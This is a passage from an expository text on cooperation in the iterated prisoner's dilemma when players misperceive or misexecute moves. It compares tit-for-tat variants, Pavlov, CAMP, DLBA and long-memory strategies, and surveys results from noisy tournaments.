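| Forgiveness f | Perception, symmetric | Implementation, symmetric | Perception, one-sided | Implementation, one-sided |
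|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 54% | 17% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 74% | 69% | 66% |
| 1/3 | 92% | 88% | 91% | 86% |

The collapse at low levels of forgiveness happens because the errors are one-sided. In both versions, implementation errors do slightly more harm than perception errors wherever f is above zero. So the case against generosity depends on whether real perception errors mistake cooperation for defection more often than the reverse. If they do, and real implementation errors are more evenly balanced, perception errors will be the worse problem.

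When errors are one-sided, a player can often forgive enough to sustain cooperation. In the donation game, the limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − c/(b(1 − e)), which is looser than the limit for symmetric errors. With b = 3, c = 1 and a tenth of cooperative moves misread, a player can forgive up to 63 per cent of defections, and two players who do so cooperate 94 per cent of the time. If b is only 1.2, the limit falls to about 7 per cent and cooperation to 44 per cent. One-sided misperception is therefore most damaging when b is only slightly larger than c, because the players can't forgive enough without inviting defection.

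Forgiveness that requires both players to recognise an accident also fails under perception errors. Suppose Alice forgives a defection only if Bob accepts that he was at fault. That can work when Bob defected by mistake, but if he cooperated and Alice misread it as defection, he has nothing to admit. Contrite tit-for-tat relies on this kind of recognition, and Boerlijst and colleagues find that it works with implementation errors but not with perception errors.

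### Strategies that fix the relation between payoffs

At the limit of forgiveness in the donation game, Bob gains exactly as much by cooperating as he gives up, so his long-run average payoff is the same whatever he does. Boerlijst and colleagues call such a strategy an equalizer and show how to construct one for other payoffs. With the usual payoffs, the strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) gives every opponent an average of 2.

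Equalizers belong to a larger family that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012, known as zero-determinant strategies. A player using one can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs,

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0,

where s_X is its own average, s_Y is the opponent's, and the strategy determines the three constants. The opponent's choices determine where on the line the two payoffs fall, but can't move them off it. Tit-for-tat without errors is a member of the family, and its line is s_X = s_Y.

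Observation errors weaken this control. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, showed that zero-determinant strategies still exist when each player sees the other's moves through a noisy private signal, but that the range of payoffs an equalizer can impose on its opponent shrinks as the noise increases. Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived the exact range. For the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and payoffs that follow the true moves, their formula gives a range of 0 to 2 points without errors, 0.125 to 1.875 at an error rate of 10 per cent, and a single value at one third. No equalizer exists from that rate on, and the limit on forgiveness reaches zero at the same rate.

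With discounting, an equalizer also requires players to care more about the future as errors become more common. In the same game, the lowest discount factor at which one exists rises from 0.33 without errors to 0.42 at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.56 at 20 per cent.

Mamiya and Ichinose (2019) showed in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* that the only memory-one strategies that can enforce a linear payoff relationship when errors are present are zero-determinant strategies and unconditional strategies, which cooperate with the same probability after every outcome. The same is true without errors.

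Mamiya and Ichinose prove that, under observation errors, tit-for-tat enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs only if R + P = T + S. The donation game meets this condition, but the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 do not. Even when the condition holds, the relation no longer guarantees equal payoffs. In their example, T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, each player misreads a tenth of the other's moves, and each player's payoff depends on its own move and the move it perceives. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat then averages 0.10 and the defector 0.27, because tit-for-tat sometimes mistakes defection for cooperation and cooperates in return. Against an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat averages 0.90 and its partner 0.73, because tit-for-tat sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection and defects in return.

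Extortionate strategies are the members of the family that claim a fixed multiple of the opponent's gains. Without errors, an extortioner can guarantee that it never scores less than its opponent. It must never cooperate after mutual defection, but it must sometimes cooperate after exploiting its opponent, or the opponent would have no reason to keep cooperating. Hao and colleagues prove that perception errors make these requirements incompatible. An extortioner that mistakes mutual defection for successful exploitation will sometimes cooperate when it should not, and its opponent can then score more than it does.

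A weaker form of extortion is still possible. With the same payoffs and error rate, Mamiya and Ichinose construct a strategy whose average payoff rises by 15 points for every point its opponent's rises. Against a permanent defector, it averages 0.11 and the defector 0.24. If the opponent switches to unconditional cooperation, the opponent's average rises only to 0.31, while the extortioner's rises to 1.08. Implementation errors also rule out guaranteed extortion, because a player who makes them will cooperate after mutual defection with probability at least e, whatever its strategy prescribes.

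## Why contrition fails when players misperceive

Generous tit-for-tat ends a feud by forgiving some defections at random. Under contrite tit-for-tat (cTFT), the feud ends when the player at fault accepts one punishment without retaliating. Contrition repairs implementation errors better than the usual level of generosity, but it fails after a perception error because neither player believes it is at fault.

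### The rules of standing

The economist Robert Sugden described the strategy in his 1986 book *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* and called it T1. Each player is in either good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. Under the rules that Boerlijst and colleagues give, a player who cooperates is in good standing afterwards. A player who defects is in bad standing afterwards unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing.

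| Your standing | Partner's standing | cTFT's move | Standing if you cooperate | Standing if you defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | C | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | D | Good | Good |
| Bad | Good | C | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | C | Good | Bad |

Under this strategy, a player defects in only one of the four cases, which is also the only case in which they can do so without losing standing.

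Suppose that Alice and Bob both play cTFT and Bob defects by accident in round 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves (Alice, Bob)** | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, C |
| **Standing afterwards (Alice, Bob)** | good, good | good, bad | good, good | good, good |

In round 3 Alice defects to punish Bob, and Bob cooperates because his own standing is bad. Cooperating restores his standing, and Alice keeps hers because he provoked her. Since both are now in good standing, they cooperate in round 4 under cTFT, whereas under tit-for-tat Bob would defect in retaliation.

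With the usual payoffs, each player gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, one less than if Bob had not slipped. Alice doesn't recover everything she lost. In the donation game, she loses b when Bob slips and saves only c by punishing him, as FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* points out in its account of Sugden's argument. Sugden regarded the length of the punishment as a convention, and his strategy T2 sets it at two rounds. The punishment has to be severe enough to deter deliberate defection, but if it lasts too long, the offender may prefer to stay in bad standing and keep defecting.

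One slip leads to two defections in all, compared with an average of three under generous tit-for-tat with f = 1/3. If each move goes wrong with probability e, there are 2e rounds in which one player owes the other a punishment for every round in which neither does. The players make 1 − e of their moves cooperatively in the settled rounds and half of them in the others, so they cooperate

1/(1 + 2e)

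of the time overall. At an error rate of 1 per cent that is 98.0 per cent, against 97.1 for generous tit-for-tat. At 10 per cent it is 83.3 against 78.6.

### Contrition among players who slip

Bob accepts his punishment out of self-interest. If he cooperates in round 3, he gets 0 in that round and 3 in each round after it. If he keeps defecting, so does Alice, and he gets 1 per round. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is better for him whenever δ is above 1/3. Alice also gains from punishing him, since she gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. When δ is above 2/3, neither player gains from deliberate defection, so cTFT is the best reply to itself in every situation, including those that arise only by mistake.

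This property makes cTFT evolutionarily stable. Boyd proved in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake and the strategy is the best response to itself after every sequence of moves. He showed that a modified tit-for-tat meets the condition.

Against a permanent defector, cTFT cooperates once and then defects, just as tit-for-tat does. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore find it as good as tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors, while Pavlov and generous tit-for-tat do very poorly. They also simulated evolving populations that started with permanent defectors and in which players slipped once per thousand moves. Of 100 populations, 79 ended up playing cTFT or close relatives of it when T = 5.5, and 71 did when T = 3.5.

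Wu and Axelrod tested contrition against a more varied set of opponents, in a paper that Axelrod reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*. They took the 63 programs from Axelrod's second tournament and reversed 1 per cent of intended moves. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgave 10 per cent of defections, scored higher than any of the 63, and contrite tit-for-tat (cTFT) scored higher than all but five. They then ran an ecological simulation, in which programs that score well gain a larger share of the next generation. After 2,000 generations, cTFT made up 97 per cent of the population.

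The order changed because contrition corrects only a player's own errors. If a tit-for-tat player defects by accident against cTFT, the two take turns defecting until another error occurs. The original programs had been written for a game without errors, so many of them could not correct their own. As those programs died out, cTFT increasingly met partners that could correct their own errors.

The choice of opponents limits how far this result generalises. The original field suited reciprocating strategies, and Knight and colleagues find that several lesser-known entries do well when there is noise or the field is more diverse. Signorino's *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (1996) supports the result with other simulations, which compared errors in different directions. Herrera and Kydd report that cTFT came to dominate the population in those simulations when errors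 turned cooperation into defection.

A contrite player also doesn't have to guess what its partner intended. Axelrod describes a demonstration at a 1988 conference where a Soviet and an American security specialist played nine rounds. Each move had a one-in-six chance of going wrong, and players learned only about their own mishaps. The Soviet player thought most of the American's defections were accidents, but she was defecting on purpose because she expected him to forgive her. She won by 25 points to 15. Axelrod calculated that with the same accidents, two contrite players would have scored 27 and 22. It was a single game, but it shows how a player can exploit a partner who excuses apparent accidents.

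### What contrition takes for granted

The case for accepting one punishment and moving on rests on three premises:

1. The offender knows that it has offended.
2. The victim knows that the offender knows.
3. Both agree on who provoked whom.

The first premise gives the offender a reason to make amends. The second lets the victim punish without expecting retaliation, and the third keeps the punishment from counting as a new offence.

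An implementation error means only that a player did something he did not intend. Bob still sees that he defected, Alice knows that he saw it, and both work out the same standings from the same moves.

Contrition depends on the players agreeing about who defected, and a perception error removes that agreement. If Bob cooperates but Alice sees a defection, Bob doesn't know of any offence, because he committed none. Alice wrongly assumes that he knows he defected, so they disagree about whether her punishment was justified.

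The players must agree for these premises to hold, but they can both be wrong. If both read the same false courier report, Bob can accept one punishment for an offence he didn't commit, and cooperation resumes on schedule. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) therefore classes standing as public information, which some models of cooperation in larger groups also require.

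Players must also share the convention for assigning blame. Contrite and Pavlov players each recover from slips when they meet their own strategy, but Boerlijst and colleagues show that a contrite player and a Pavlov player together average only R/3 + 2(S + T + P)/9, even when both see every move correctly and slips are extremely rare. With the usual payoffs that is 2.33 points per round, well below the 3 that either strategy gets against itself.

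In international politics, one side sometimes demands contrition that the other thinks it doesn't owe. After the First World War, the Allies had Germany accept the blame in Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles. Herrera and Kydd describe how German politicians and even historians responded by promoting accounts that cleared Germany. But accepting the blame also meant accepting reparations, so Germany had a motive to deny guilt whatever its leaders believed, and its denial can't be attributed to misperception alone.

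### One misreading between contrite players

Now suppose that both players make the moves they intend, but Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation in round 2 for defection. The table shows their actual moves and how each of them judges both players' standings after each round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moves (Alice, Bob)** | C, C | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C |
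| **Alice's view (Alice, Bob)** | good, good | good, bad | good, good | good, bad | good, good |
| **Bob's view (Alice, Bob)** | good, good | good, good | bad, good | good, good | bad, good |

Alice punishes Bob in round 3 for a defection that never happened. Bob sees this as an unprovoked attack, so he punishes her in round 4. Alice thinks they were even after round 3, so she mistakes his punishment for a second offence. They keep taking turns punishing each other until another error occurs, and each averages (T + S)/2 per round, or 2.5 points with the usual payoffs.

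Both players see themselves in good standing throughout. Each would make amends if it thought it had done wrong, but neither ever does.

The players' records differ only in round 2. From round 3 on they see the same moves but still disagree about who is to blame for every defection, because under the standing rules blame depends on who started. Boerlijst and colleagues use this dependence to show that remembering a fixed number of moves can't replace tracking standing. In a long run of alternating defections, the move that determines who is to blame may have happened before the earliest move remembered.

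### Why contrite tit-for-tat becomes tit-for-tat

The feud in the table looks like one between two tit-for-tat players. If perception errors are the only errors, cTFT provably makes the same move as tit-for-tat in every round.

First, we can show by induction that Alice always sees herself in good standing. She does at the start. Suppose she still does before some later round. If she thinks Bob is in good standing, she cooperates, which always gives good standing. If she thinks he is in bad standing, she defects, and she keeps her good standing because his is bad. Since she always carries out the move she intends, she also sees herself in good standing before the next round.

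Second, Alice thinks Bob is in bad standing exactly when she last saw him defect. If she saw him cooperate, she considers his standing good. A defection would be justified only if she had been in bad standing herself, and she believes she never has been. She therefore defects if and only if she last saw him defect, as in tit-for-tat.

All the results for tit-for-tat under perception errors therefore apply to cTFT, including the fall to 50 per cent cooperation in long games when misreadings occur in both directions. The proof also holds whatever strategy Bob plays and however often he slips. Contrition never affects Alice's play as long as she makes no slips herself.

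The equivalence no longer holds exactly when implementation errors also occur. After her own slip, Alice sees that her standing is bad and lets Bob's next defection pass, whereas a tit-for-tat player would answer it. How much this helps depends on the mix of errors. Let u be the chance of a slip per move and v the chance of a misreading per observation, with both small and equally likely in either direction. Cooperation turns into a feud at a rate of 2v per round. A feud returns to cooperation at a rate of u + v, because a player may cooperate by accident when it meant to punish, or its partner may miss the punishment. A feud turns into mutual defection at a rate of v, and mutual defection turns back into a feud at a rate of 2(u + v). In the long run, the players cooperate a fraction

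(u + v)/(u + 2v)

of the time. This is one half if all errors are misreadings and two thirds if the two kinds are equally common. Even if only one error in ten is a misreading, it is 91 per cent, and making both kinds rarer in the same proportion doesn't raise it. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, approaches full cooperation as errors become rarer.

### Remorse

Boerlijst and colleagues also introduce a stricter relative of cTFT called Remorse. A player using it cooperates only if its own standing is bad or both players cooperated in the last round. Remorse is evolutionarily stable under implementation errors with the usual payoffs.

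If Bob defects by mistake against Alice, another Remorse player, she punishes him by defecting in the next round while he cooperates. Both then defect, because both are in good standing and they did not both cooperate in the last round. Those defections were unprovoked, so both players fall into bad standing and cooperate from the next round on. Recovery takes one round longer than under cTFT.

After a misreading, Remorse does worse than cTFT. The players settle into a four-round cycle in which one exploits the other, both defect, the roles reverse, and both defect again. Each averages

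(T + S + 2P)/4,

or 1.75 points with the usual payoffs.

Unlike contrite players, Remorse players can come to see themselves at fault after a misreading, but the two never do so at the same time. Mutual defection restores cooperation only if it leaves both players in bad standing. After a misreading, one player always thinks its own defection was justified, so it keeps punishing while the other makes amends. Prudent Pavlov, another strategy from the same paper, avoids this problem because it marks only the player's own defections, not the partner's standing.

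## Strategies that recover from both kinds of error

Two contrite players keep defecting after one misreads a move, because each waits for the other to make amends. Several other rules avoid this by ignoring who started the trouble. A player using one of them cooperates again after a certain pattern of recent moves, such as both players defecting in the same round.

| Strategy | The player defects if |
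|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | the two players made different moves last round |
| **Prudent Pavlov** | their moves differed last round, or both defected last round for the first time since their moves differed |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | the partner defected in both of the last two rounds |
| **Cooperate After Mutual Punishment (CAMP)** | it cooperated last round and the partner defected |
| **Don't Look Back in Anger (DLBA)** | its last payoff was S, unless the one before was T; or its last two payoffs were S and then P |

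Boerlijst and colleagues introduced Prudent Pavlov, and Herrera and Kydd introduced CAMP and DLBA. The DLBA rule uses the payoffs the player infers from the moves it saw.

### One error, step by step

In both tables below, Alice and Bob use the same rule and cooperate in round 1. Each cell gives Alice's true move and then Bob's. In the first table, Bob defects by accident in round 2.

| Implementation error | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
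|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | C, D | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **Prudent Pavlov** | C, D | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **CAMP** | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| **DLBA** | C, D | D, C | C, C | C, C |

In the second table, Bob cooperates in round 2 but Alice sees a defection.

| Perception error | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
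| **Pavlov** | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **Prudent Pavlov** | C, C | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **CAMP** | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| **DLBA** | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Pavlov players recover because each defects after seeing that their moves differed and cooperates after seeing that they matched. Alice's misreading makes her defect alone in round 3, so both players defect in round 4 and cooperate in round 5. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that Pavlov also recovers if a player misreads its own move.

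Under DLBA, a player who gets T in one round and S in the next then cooperates. After his slip, Bob gets T in round 2 and S in round 3, so he accepts one punishment and cooperates, as a contrite player would. After the misreading, Alice gets T and then S. She still believes that Bob defected first, in round 2, but her rule depends only on the last two rounds, so she cooperates instead of answering his retaliation.

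Tit-for-two-tats players ignore a single defection, whether it happened or was misperceived. Even if Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation for defection twice in a row, she defects only once, and Bob ignores it.

CAMP players return to cooperation immediately after mutual defection, but a single error during mutual cooperation makes them take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do. The player who has just cooperated alone defects next, while the player who has just defected alone cooperates. Herrera and Kydd acknowledge that CAMP can fall into such cycles, and say that more noise or the partner's cooperation can end them. Whether more noise helps depends on the type of error. An implementation error by either player makes their moves match, and they cooperate again in the same round or the next. A perception error ends the cycle only if the player who has just been exploited mistakes the defection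 for cooperation. Players never make that mistake in Herrera and Kydd's model, so if misreading cooperation as defection were the only possible error, two CAMP players who began alternating would never stop.

In long games with rare errors that are equally likely in either direction, CAMP players cooperate 75 per cent of the time under implementation errors and 67 per cent under perception errors. Both figures are higher than tit-for-tat's 50 per cent because mutual defection between CAMP players doesn't last.

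### What one error costs

With the usual payoffs, two players together earn 6 points a round if both cooperate, 5 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. A lone defection therefore lowers the pair's total by 1 point, and a mutual defection lowers it by 4. The table shows how many points the pair loses in total after one error when both players use the same rule, with generous and contrite tit-for-tat included for comparison. The last column shows what a player using the rule earns on average against a partner who always defects.

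| Strategy | Implementation error | Perception error | Average against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pavlov** | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| **Prudent Pavlov** | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| **Tit-for-two-tats** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **CAMP** | 1 per round until another error ends the feud | 1 per round until another error ends the feud | 0.50 |
| **DLBA** | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (f = 1/3)** | 3 on average | 2 on average | 0.67 |
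| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 2 | 1 per round until another error ends the feud | 1 |

These losses apply when payoffs depend on the true moves. If payoffs depend on the perceived moves, as in Herrera and Kydd's model, Alice also gets 0 instead of 3 in the round she misreads, which adds 3 points to the loss from every perception error.

Pavlov's losses look large here mainly because mutual defection reduces the pair's total so much with these payoffs. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each defection reduces the pair's total by 2 points, whatever the other player does. After one error, a pair of Pavlov players loses 6 points and a pair of DLBA players loses 4. A pair of generous tit-for-tat players loses an average of 6 points after a slip and 4 after a misreading.

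Pavlov's cooperation rate is the same under both types of error, because the two change its four probabilities in the same way. If each player errs with probability e, the rate is

1 − e − 2e(1 − e)(1 − 2e).

That is 97.1 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent and 75.6 per cent at 10 per cent. Generous tit-for-tat players do about as well under implementation errors at the 1 per cent rate, and better under implementation errors at 10 per cent and perception errors at either rate.

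### Why Prudent Pavlov pays for an extra round

Under Pavlov, one player bears the whole loss from an error. When Bob defects by mistake, he gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of mutual cooperation. Alice gets 0 and then 1, so she loses 5 points. When Alice misreads Bob's move, she loses nothing and Bob loses 5 points, although he had cooperated and made no mistake.

A deliberate defection costs Bob nothing either, and with any discounting he gains from it, so the usual payoffs fail Pavlov's stability condition, R + δR > T + δP. Under Prudent Pavlov, a second round of mutual defection follows, and Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition as

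R + δR + δ²R > T + δP + δ²P.

With the usual payoffs, this holds when δ + δ² is above 1, which means δ is above about 0.62. A player who defects gets 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds instead of 9. The extra round increases the loss per honest error from 5 points to 9, but it deters deliberate defection.

Punishment can last longer still. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes a family of all-or-none strategies. A player using the version with memory k cooperates only if, in each of the last k rounds, everyone cooperated or everyone defected. Pavlov is the version with k = 1, and the version with k = 2 recovers from a single error along the same path as Prudent Pavlov. With the usual payoffs, two such players lose 1 + 4k points to an error. In the donation game with δ close to 1, the strategy deters defection if b/c is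 above 1 + 1/k, so the required ratio falls from 2 for Pavlov to 1.5 for k = 2 and 1.33 for k = 3. A pair therefore needs a long punishment if cooperation is only slightly better than defection, but can use a short one and lose little to errors if the relationship is valuable.

### Private marks on one's own defections

A Prudent Pavlov player has to tell the first round of mutual defection from the second. Boerlijst and colleagues solve this with a mark, 1 or 0, that each player puts on its own defections:

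- If the players' moves differed last round, defect and mark the defection 1.
- If both defected and your own defection had mark 1, defect again and mark it 0.
- If both defected and your own defection had mark 0, cooperate.

An accidental defection gets a mark of 0. The partner never sees the mark and doesn't need to, because the mark doesn't affect how the partner should judge the move.

Each new standing depends on the previous ones, so a contrite player's single false belief affects every later judgement. Prudent Pavlov's marks don't carry a mistake forward in this way, because both players return to mark 1 whenever they both see that their moves differ, whatever their marks were before.

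The reset works even when their marks disagree. Suppose Alice, while recovering from her first misreading, also mistakes Bob's defection in round 4 for cooperation. She thinks their moves differed and marks her next defection 1, while Bob marks his 0. Bob is one step ahead, so in round 6 he cooperates while she still defects. Both see the mismatch and restart the count, and they cooperate from round 9.

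### The price of recovering

A player who recovers from misreadings has to let some partners come out ahead. Suppose Alice and Bob each return to cooperation only if the other has defected no more often than they have. Alice has defected m times and Bob n times, but Alice has misread one of his cooperative moves as a defection. By her count he has defected n + 1 times, so she cooperates only if m is at least n + 1. Bob cooperates only if n is at least m. These conditions can't both hold, so unless another error corrects the count, Alice or Bob must forgive a defection that, by their own record, they never matched. If a player always does this, a partner can defect on purpose and be forgiven too.

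Each rule gives a different partner this opening:

- **Pavlov and CAMP.** A player using either rule cooperates every second round with a permanent defector, who averages 3 points, as much as from mutual cooperation. CAMP therefore needs to meet Pavlov's stability condition too.
- **Prudent Pavlov.** A player cooperates with a permanent defector every third round. The defector averages 2.33, which is more than its victim gets but less than it could earn by cooperating.
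- **Tit-for-two-tats.** A permanent defector exploits the player only twice. But a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation never defects twice running, so it never provokes retaliation. It averages 4 points and the player 1.5. Two tit-for-two-tats players are therefore never in equilibrium, however much they value the future.
- **DLBA.** After two rounds of mutual defection a player tries cooperating again, however often the partner has refused before. A permanent defector therefore exploits it every third round.

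A cleverer partner can also exploit DLBA's tolerance of retaliation by repeatedly defecting twice and then cooperating once. The DLBA player ignores the first defection because it has just received a T, then answers the second by defecting, which earns it another T. The partner averages (5 + 5 + 0)/3 = 3.33 points, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. The cycle beats steady cooperation if 2T + S is greater than 3R. This isn't true of the payoffs in Herrera and Kydd's tournament (T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 1), so DLBA is safer there than with the usual payoffs.

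Pavlov and Prudent Pavlov players can also exploit a partner who always cooperates. A single slip or misreading makes them defect, and since the two players' moves then differ in every round, they keep defecting until another error occurs. Murase and Baek require a successful strategy to exploit unconditional cooperators, because otherwise these cooperators can spread by chance, and defectors could then easily exploit them. However, the partner may face a long run of defections because the other player misread one cooperative move.

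### CAMP is an older rule

CAMP had already been studied under the name "firm-but-fair", although Herrera and Kydd write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied CAMP or DLBA before. A CAMP player considers only the last round, and cooperates after R, T and P but not after S, which is (1, 0, 1, 1) in the four-number notation. *Evolution of cooperation through cumulative reciprocity*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), lists the same numbers for firm-but-fair. *Adaptive Strategy Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002) credits the strategy to two papers from 1994, one by Frean and one by Nowak and Sigmund.

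The rule also appears in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) call it Forgiver and define it as a machine with two states. In the first, the player cooperates, moving to the second if the partner defects. In the second, the player defects once and then returns to the first, whatever the partner does.

Forgiver works well in the game Zagorsky and colleagues studied earlier, where the players take turns to move, because it recovers from a slip without help. If Bob defects by accident, Alice defects in reply, and Bob then defects again. When Alice next moves, her own last move was also a defection, so she cooperates, and then Bob does too. The slip leads to three defections, including the accident itself. A misreading leads to only two, because the sequence starts with Alice's reply.

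In the simultaneous game, Alice has already returned to cooperation by the time Bob retaliates. She then sees his retaliation as exploiting her cooperation, so she defects again. Whether CAMP corrects errors thus depends on the timing of moves. Governments that wait for each other's response before acting are closer to the turn-taking game, so CAMP may suit some of Herrera and Kydd's cases better than their simultaneous model implies.

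### Long-memory designs

Computers have made it possible to search for much more elaborate strategies. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for strategies they call "friendly rivals". Two players who use the same friendly rival strategy cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare, and a player who uses one never does worse in the long run than their partner, whatever strategy the partner uses. No memory-one strategy has both properties once players can make errors, but Murase and Baek found about 7 trillion that do among the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic strategies with a memory of three rounds.

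The strategy CAPRI is named after its five rules: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish the partner's defection once, recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection, and in all other cases defect. After a slip, the other player defects once and cooperation resumes, so the error leads to a loss of 2 points, as with DLBA.

In that paper, players err only by failing to make the move they intended, but its table of prescribed moves also shows what happens after a misreading. Suppose Alice misreads Bob's cooperation in round 2. She punishes him in round 3, he punishes her in round 4, and by then her record shows that he defected, accepted punishment and defected again. None of the first four rules covers that history, so she defects in round 5. Bob's record soon looks just as bad, and from round 6 both defect in every round.

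A later slip into cooperation rescues them, because the recovery rule then applies. A later misreading doesn't. If Alice mistakes a defection for cooperation, she tries to cooperate, but Bob saw nothing to respond to and defects, and within a few rounds they are back where they were. As before, let u be the chance of a slip per move and v the chance of a misreading per observation. Misreadings end cooperation at a rate of 2v per round and slips restore it at a rate of 2u, so in the long run two CAPRI players cooperate

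u/(u + v)

of the time. This is one half if the two errors are equally common. With misreadings alone it approaches zero as they become rarer, since it takes at least two of them close together to restore cooperation.

In their public-goods paper, which extends CAPRI to larger groups, Murase and Baek say explicitly that they considered only implementation errors. They add that players can recover from a misreading if misreadings are rare enough, because full defection removes the disagreement between the players' records and further errors then restore cooperation. By the formula above, cooperation approaches 100 per cent only if misreadings are much rarer than implementation errors.

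The same limit applies to an earlier friendly rival that combines tit-for-tat with its opposite. After noticing its own mistake, a player using this strategy switches to doing the reverse of its partner's last move. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, assume that all players see the moves actually made. They note that the strategy can correct misreadings only if these occur on a much longer time scale than slips. A player who misreads its partner notices no mistake of its own, so it keeps playing tit-for-tat and the players continue to retaliate against each other.

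Keeping a record of the whole game doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues propose cumulative reciprocity, in which a player defects only when the partner's total defections exceed its own by more than a fixed tolerance. Their model, too, includes only slips. Two players using the strategy share the same totals and can forgive many accidents if they roughly balance out. Misreadings of cooperation as defection accumulate, because each adds a defection to one player's count that the other never records, and nothing later removes it. With a tolerance of 1, the players can absorb two such misreadings between them. After the third they take turns defecting, and after the fourth both defect permanently.

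## Tournaments and evolutionary simulations with both errors

A strategy that does well against itself can do badly against others. Tournaments and evolutionary simulations test each strategy against a mix of others, so the results depend on which strategies compete as well as on which errors occur.

### The first noisy tournaments

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive any given choice by its partner. The errors went in both directions, and a 200-move game had about four of them. The programs defected a good deal more, but to Axelrod's surprise tit-for-tat still won. It often fell into long runs of alternating retaliation, but a second misperception could end them. Many other programs were less forgiving and recovered less often. By the earlier calculation, two tit-for-tat players would cooperate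 about 62 per cent of the time over such a game, so tit-for-tat won because its rivals performed even worse with errors.

Tit-for-tat did much worse when Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of reversing each intended move. The average cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Borufsen's program, which can break out of both alternating and mutual defection, came tenth. The type of error can't explain why tit-for-tat itself did worse, because a tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move equally often under implementation errors and perception errors. The main difference is probably the opponents, since the second tournament had many more elaborate programs.

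Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament of 272 strategies. The best of Axelrod's original entrants came 16th without errors, fifth with 1 per cent implementation errors and third with 5 per cent. Some of the old programs could evidently recover from errors, an ability the original tournament never tested. These recent tournaments did not include perception errors.

In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) held a tournament in which players could not monitor each other accurately. Players chose how much to cooperate, not just whether to. According to Ioannou, tit-for-tat came eighth of 13, and a strategy called Nice-And-Forgiving won. A player using it cooperates fully as long as its partner's cooperation stays above a threshold. If the partner's cooperation falls below the threshold, the player retaliates, but returns to full cooperation before the partner does, provided the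 partner still cooperates to some minimum extent.

This kind of generosity is especially useful when choices are graded. Suppose players can give each other up to 10 units, and Alice gives 10 but Bob sees only 8. If Bob matches what he sees, he gives 8, and Alice then has a lower amount to match. Errors in the other direction can't fully make up for this, because nobody can give more than 10. A Nice-And-Forgiving player stops the decline by ignoring small shortfalls.

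Nice-And-Forgiving scored less than its partner in every pairing, while VIGILANT, which came last, outscored all of its partners. VIGILANT retaliated sharply whenever it inferred anything less than full cooperation, so it beat its partners but both sides scored low. Ioannou doubts that Nice-And-Forgiving would do as well against other sets of strategies, because a partner with no interest in joint gains could exploit its generosity.

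*Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* analyses whole classes of strategies and finds that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. It also finds that noise can help some strategies that never defect first. For example, if a tit-for-tat player meets a partner who opens with two defections and then plays tit-for-tat, without errors both defect from the second round on and earn 1 point per round. Misreadings in both directions eventually raise that to the usual long-run average of 2.25.

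### Herrera and Kydd's tournament

Herrera and Kydd designed their tournament to find out which strategies do well when players make both types of error. They entered nine:

- **Five that can return to cooperation:** cTFT, generous tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats, CAMP and DLBA.
- **One that never forgives:** grim trigger.
- **Three that defect without provocation:** always-defect, an alternator that defects every other round, and a version of tit-for-tat that cheats 5 per cent of the time.

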